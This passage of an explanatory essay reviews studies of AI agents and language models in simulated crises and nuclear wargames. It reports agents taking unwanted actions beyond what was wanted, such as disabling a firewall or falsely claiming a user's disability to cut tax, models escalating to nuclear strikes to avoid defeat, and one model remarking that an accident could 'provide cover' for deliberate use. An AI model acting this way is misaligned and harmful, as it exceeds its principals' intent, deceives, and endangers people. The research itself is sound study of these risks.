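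On average, nine models showed an intention to press on in 80.8 per cent of the tasks and fully carried out the unwanted action in 41.3 per cent. The first rate ranged from 63.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the smaller models did little damage because they weren't capable enough to finish. Instructions to consider the context, or to stop and reflect before acting, lowered the rates, but many failures remained.

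A second language model judged whether each agent had shown this tendency, and it agreed with human judges on 93.75 per cent of a sample of 48 runs. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the average does not estimate how often it happens in normal use. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not apply to models released since.

The benchmark also includes both errors that a captain can make. An agent that turns off the firewall because the user asked is following the words too literally. An agent that picks a script by its name, or claims that the user has a disability in order to reduce a tax bill, is filling a gap with a bad guess. The models went ahead with 87.4 per cent of the contradictory or impossible tasks and 74.0 per cent of those with missing information. Telling agents to be less literal might help with the first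 error but encourage the second, whereas telling them to stop and ask the user would help with both.

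## Language models given discretion in simulated crises

Researchers have let language models decide what countries do in simulated crises, to see how AI agents behave when they have an opponent. An agent that departs from the wording of its order has to rely on its own judgement. If that judgement tends towards escalation, following an outdated order may be less dangerous.

Much of this work builds on an experiment that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. In each game, one language model played all eight countries, each with its own history and aims, over 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and sudden escalations followed no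 predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones, with violent or nuclear choices as rare outliers. It also reports that Xu and others found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

### A prompt to think about de-escalation

Elbaum and Panter reran a simplified version of this game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, playing ten games per condition. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. In one condition, they added an instruction to a prompt of about 1,800 words. They asked each country to write down private thoughts about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before it acted. The mean escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76.

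A similar instruction to balance objectives against unwanted responses from adversaries lowered the score to 4.61. A 50-word summary of research on how conflicts escalate lowered it by only 8 per cent. Instructions about what to consider therefore seem to have worked better than information about escalation, although the comparison is rough because each condition had only ten games.

Reducing the randomness of the model's choices to near zero, with no extra words in the prompt, also lowered the score, to 3.33. Some of the original escalation was therefore probably due to chance, since a single nuclear attack adds 60 points. The model made about six nuclear attacks across ten games without the de-escalation prompt and none with it.

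The experiment used one weak model, and stronger ones may respond differently. Elbaum and Panter argue that a model with little safety training is a hard test because better-trained models should be easier to restrain. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their scores also leave out whether the countries achieved their aims, so a government that did not resist an invasion could score very well. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they counted fights that nobody ordered but not live orders that the agent wrongly dropped.

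### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more capable models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, including one for each model against a copy of itself.

On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing. The 30 possible actions included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and a return to the starting positions. The rest ran from diplomatic protests to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

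The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and the wider the gap between the two actions, the more it gained. A lead of five points won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
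| Games in which it reached the level of threatening cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

By Payne's count, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The count appears to include every action above a certain level, and some of those actions were only threats, so the number of games with actual nuclear use may be slightly lower. In the one exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

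No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. When a model eased off, it used less violence but conceded nothing. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

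Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. When it was behind on the final turn of a contest over mining rights, it wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won the game.

As Payne acknowledges, however, the deadlines came with particular scenarios. In one, the players were told that defeat would destroy their government, and in another that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation". Some of the change may be a response to those warnings. The mining contest supports Payne's emphasis on time because nobody's survival was at stake, but there too the players were told that the loser would get nothing.

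Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolates the effect of a known ending in a much simpler game. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking a peaceful opponent, second best if both remain peaceful, worse if both attack, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing. War ended 65 per cent of 80 games when the agents did not know how long the game would last, and every game when they knew it would last exactly ten rounds. In the last round there is no future peace to protect, so attacking gives the better result. An agent that expects an attack in round ten therefore has a reason to attack in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

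Chupilkin also let agents exchange public messages in games of unknown length, and the share of games that ended in war fell to 42.5 per cent. The messages were not binding, but they gave each agent some reason to expect the other to wait. The two cable-defence systems in the earlier model had no such reason.

When a model chose a nuclear-level action, Payne's game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more violent one, to simulate an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents. In one, it had chosen several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the game replaced them with an attack on the enemy's cities. Gemini chose its all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario that included a warning against hesitating.

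Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. That side could explain this in a public statement, but in one game Claude noted that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. The patrol captain's government would want the other side to know that she had fired by mistake, but a government that wants to look dangerous may prefer to let the other side believe she meant it.

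### How much the wording matters

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) tested eight models in a game about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Over five rounds, each player chose among eight actions, four of which counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive statements, and threatening to leave or weaken an alliance.

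In the English-language games, 10.7 per cent of choices were escalatory under a neutral prompt. When the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, the figure rose to 28.6 per cent. All eight models became more escalatory, though Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed. When the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the figure was 10.9 per cent.

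The legal prompt made almost no difference to escalation compared with the neutral prompt. Adl and Williams describe it as strongly reducing escalation because they compare it with the coercive prompt. The legal and coercive framings were in separate prompts, so the comparison does not show that legal language reduces escalation by a model that has already been given the coercive version. The figures are somewhat uncertain because 317 of the 2,572 English games appear to contain output from a stand-in program rather than a real model.

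The language of a prompt can change the advice a model gives. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise Alpha, an invented country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had none. A launch would destroy Beta and guarantee victory, and Beta could not retaliate. In one version Alpha was losing, in another the two were level, and in the third Alpha was far ahead and would win without a launch.

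In the third version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of 30 English runs and in no Japanese runs. When the two countries were level, the rate was 93 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. The other two Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese in at least some versions. The remaining five models launched in most runs whatever the language.

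Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in, using the version in which Alpha was far ahead. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The seemingly neutral instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate from the original 40 per cent. In the original English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 where its reasoning used moral terms such as "civilians" and in 11 of the other 17. This does not prove that the moral terms caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

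A commander who issued the same order in two languages would expect the same response. A principal can't easily predict what an agent will do if the agent's estimate of what the principal wants depends on a translator's choice or an instruction about how to reason.

### Single questions about nuclear crises

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models without a game, so there were no turns, territory or opponent to beat. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked the models what a named nuclear-armed state should do in each one. The five options were no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

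Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or use more often when given extra sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek.

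The models often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model only once could not tell whether it would give the opposite answer the next time.

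Some of the variation reflected which government the models were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. In a smaller sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Relying on stated policy is a reasonable way to infer what a government wants when it has given no order. But a model learns about such policies during training, so its information can become outdated, just as an order can.

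The benchmark has no correct answers and no human participants, so it cannot show whether experts would have been calmer than the models. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame, without nuclear options, in which Lamparth and others found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

### Wanting to win, or playing the game

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments. It used nuclear weapons in 9 of its 14 appearances in Payne's tournament and launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's contest, but it chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. DeepSeek V3.2 showed a similar gap between Touchent's contest and Jensen and colleagues' experiment, both of which ask for a single decision. These models do not seem to have a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons, so the design of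 the experiments must explain much of the difference.

The models may escalate because they infer that the people they serve want to win. Touchent's prompt included the statement that Alpha's leadership "expects you to WIN" but nothing about civilians. When Alpha was far ahead, most of the models recommended destroying a defenceless country, although a sensible adviser would have assumed that Alpha's leaders did not want to do this for no reason. If the models were inferring intent, they left out something important that the leaders cared about, like the robots with missing features in Milli and colleagues' simulations.

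The models may instead have been playing well under the rules they had. Touchent called the task an academic simulation, in which nobody dies, and launching was the only move certain to win. A model that recommended launching may have correctly understood what the experimenter had asked for. In Payne's game, a concession usually meant losing territory to any opponent that pressed on, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would bring disaster, so it is less surprising that no model conceded. Chupilkin's results also support this explanation, because telling the agents when the game would end made war universal without changing their aims.

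The evidence for the second explanation is somewhat stronger, but the two overlap, because a game with a winner suggests that somebody wants to win it. The leaders in Payne's game also had no principal within the story, so the only principal whose wishes a model could have inferred was the user who set up the game.

Stating an aim of restraint in the order should help under either explanation. A model that is guessing at its principal's wishes would learn that victory is not the only one, and a model that is playing to win would have something to weigh against the score. Elbaum and Panter kept the rules the same and changed only what the model had to think about, and the escalation score fell by more than half. A navy using such a model would therefore do better to write "without starting a larger war" into the order than to rely on the model to assume it.

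### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

None of these studies gives an agent an outdated order. There appears to be no published experiment that puts an outdated or withdrawn order in a simulated conflict and compares agents that follow it literally with agents that infer what their principal now wants. The earlier work that Jensen and colleagues review includes no such experiment.

The patrol boat case would make a suitable test. One model could play the captain with Monday's order, and another the commander on the far shore. In half of the games, there would be a truce by Thursday. The captain might hear nothing, see fishing nets, or receive a genuine or forged notice of the truce. Some captains would be told to follow the written order, others to do what their government would want now, and a third group to use their judgement only to do less than the order said.

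Researchers could then count the shots fired during the truce and the commandos let through when there was no truce. These counts would replace the invented error rates in the earlier arithmetic. Researchers could also measure how often the captain attacked something the order did not cover. If the chance of this were 10 per cent, instead of the 2 per cent assumed earlier, full inference would do better than obedience only when the order had more than a 41 per cent chance of being stale.

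The captain would also need to be able to call headquarters. Jensen and colleagues note that their fixed options did not include asking for more information, and Payne's simulated leaders had no superiors to consult. A model that escalates when it has to decide alone might ask first if it could.
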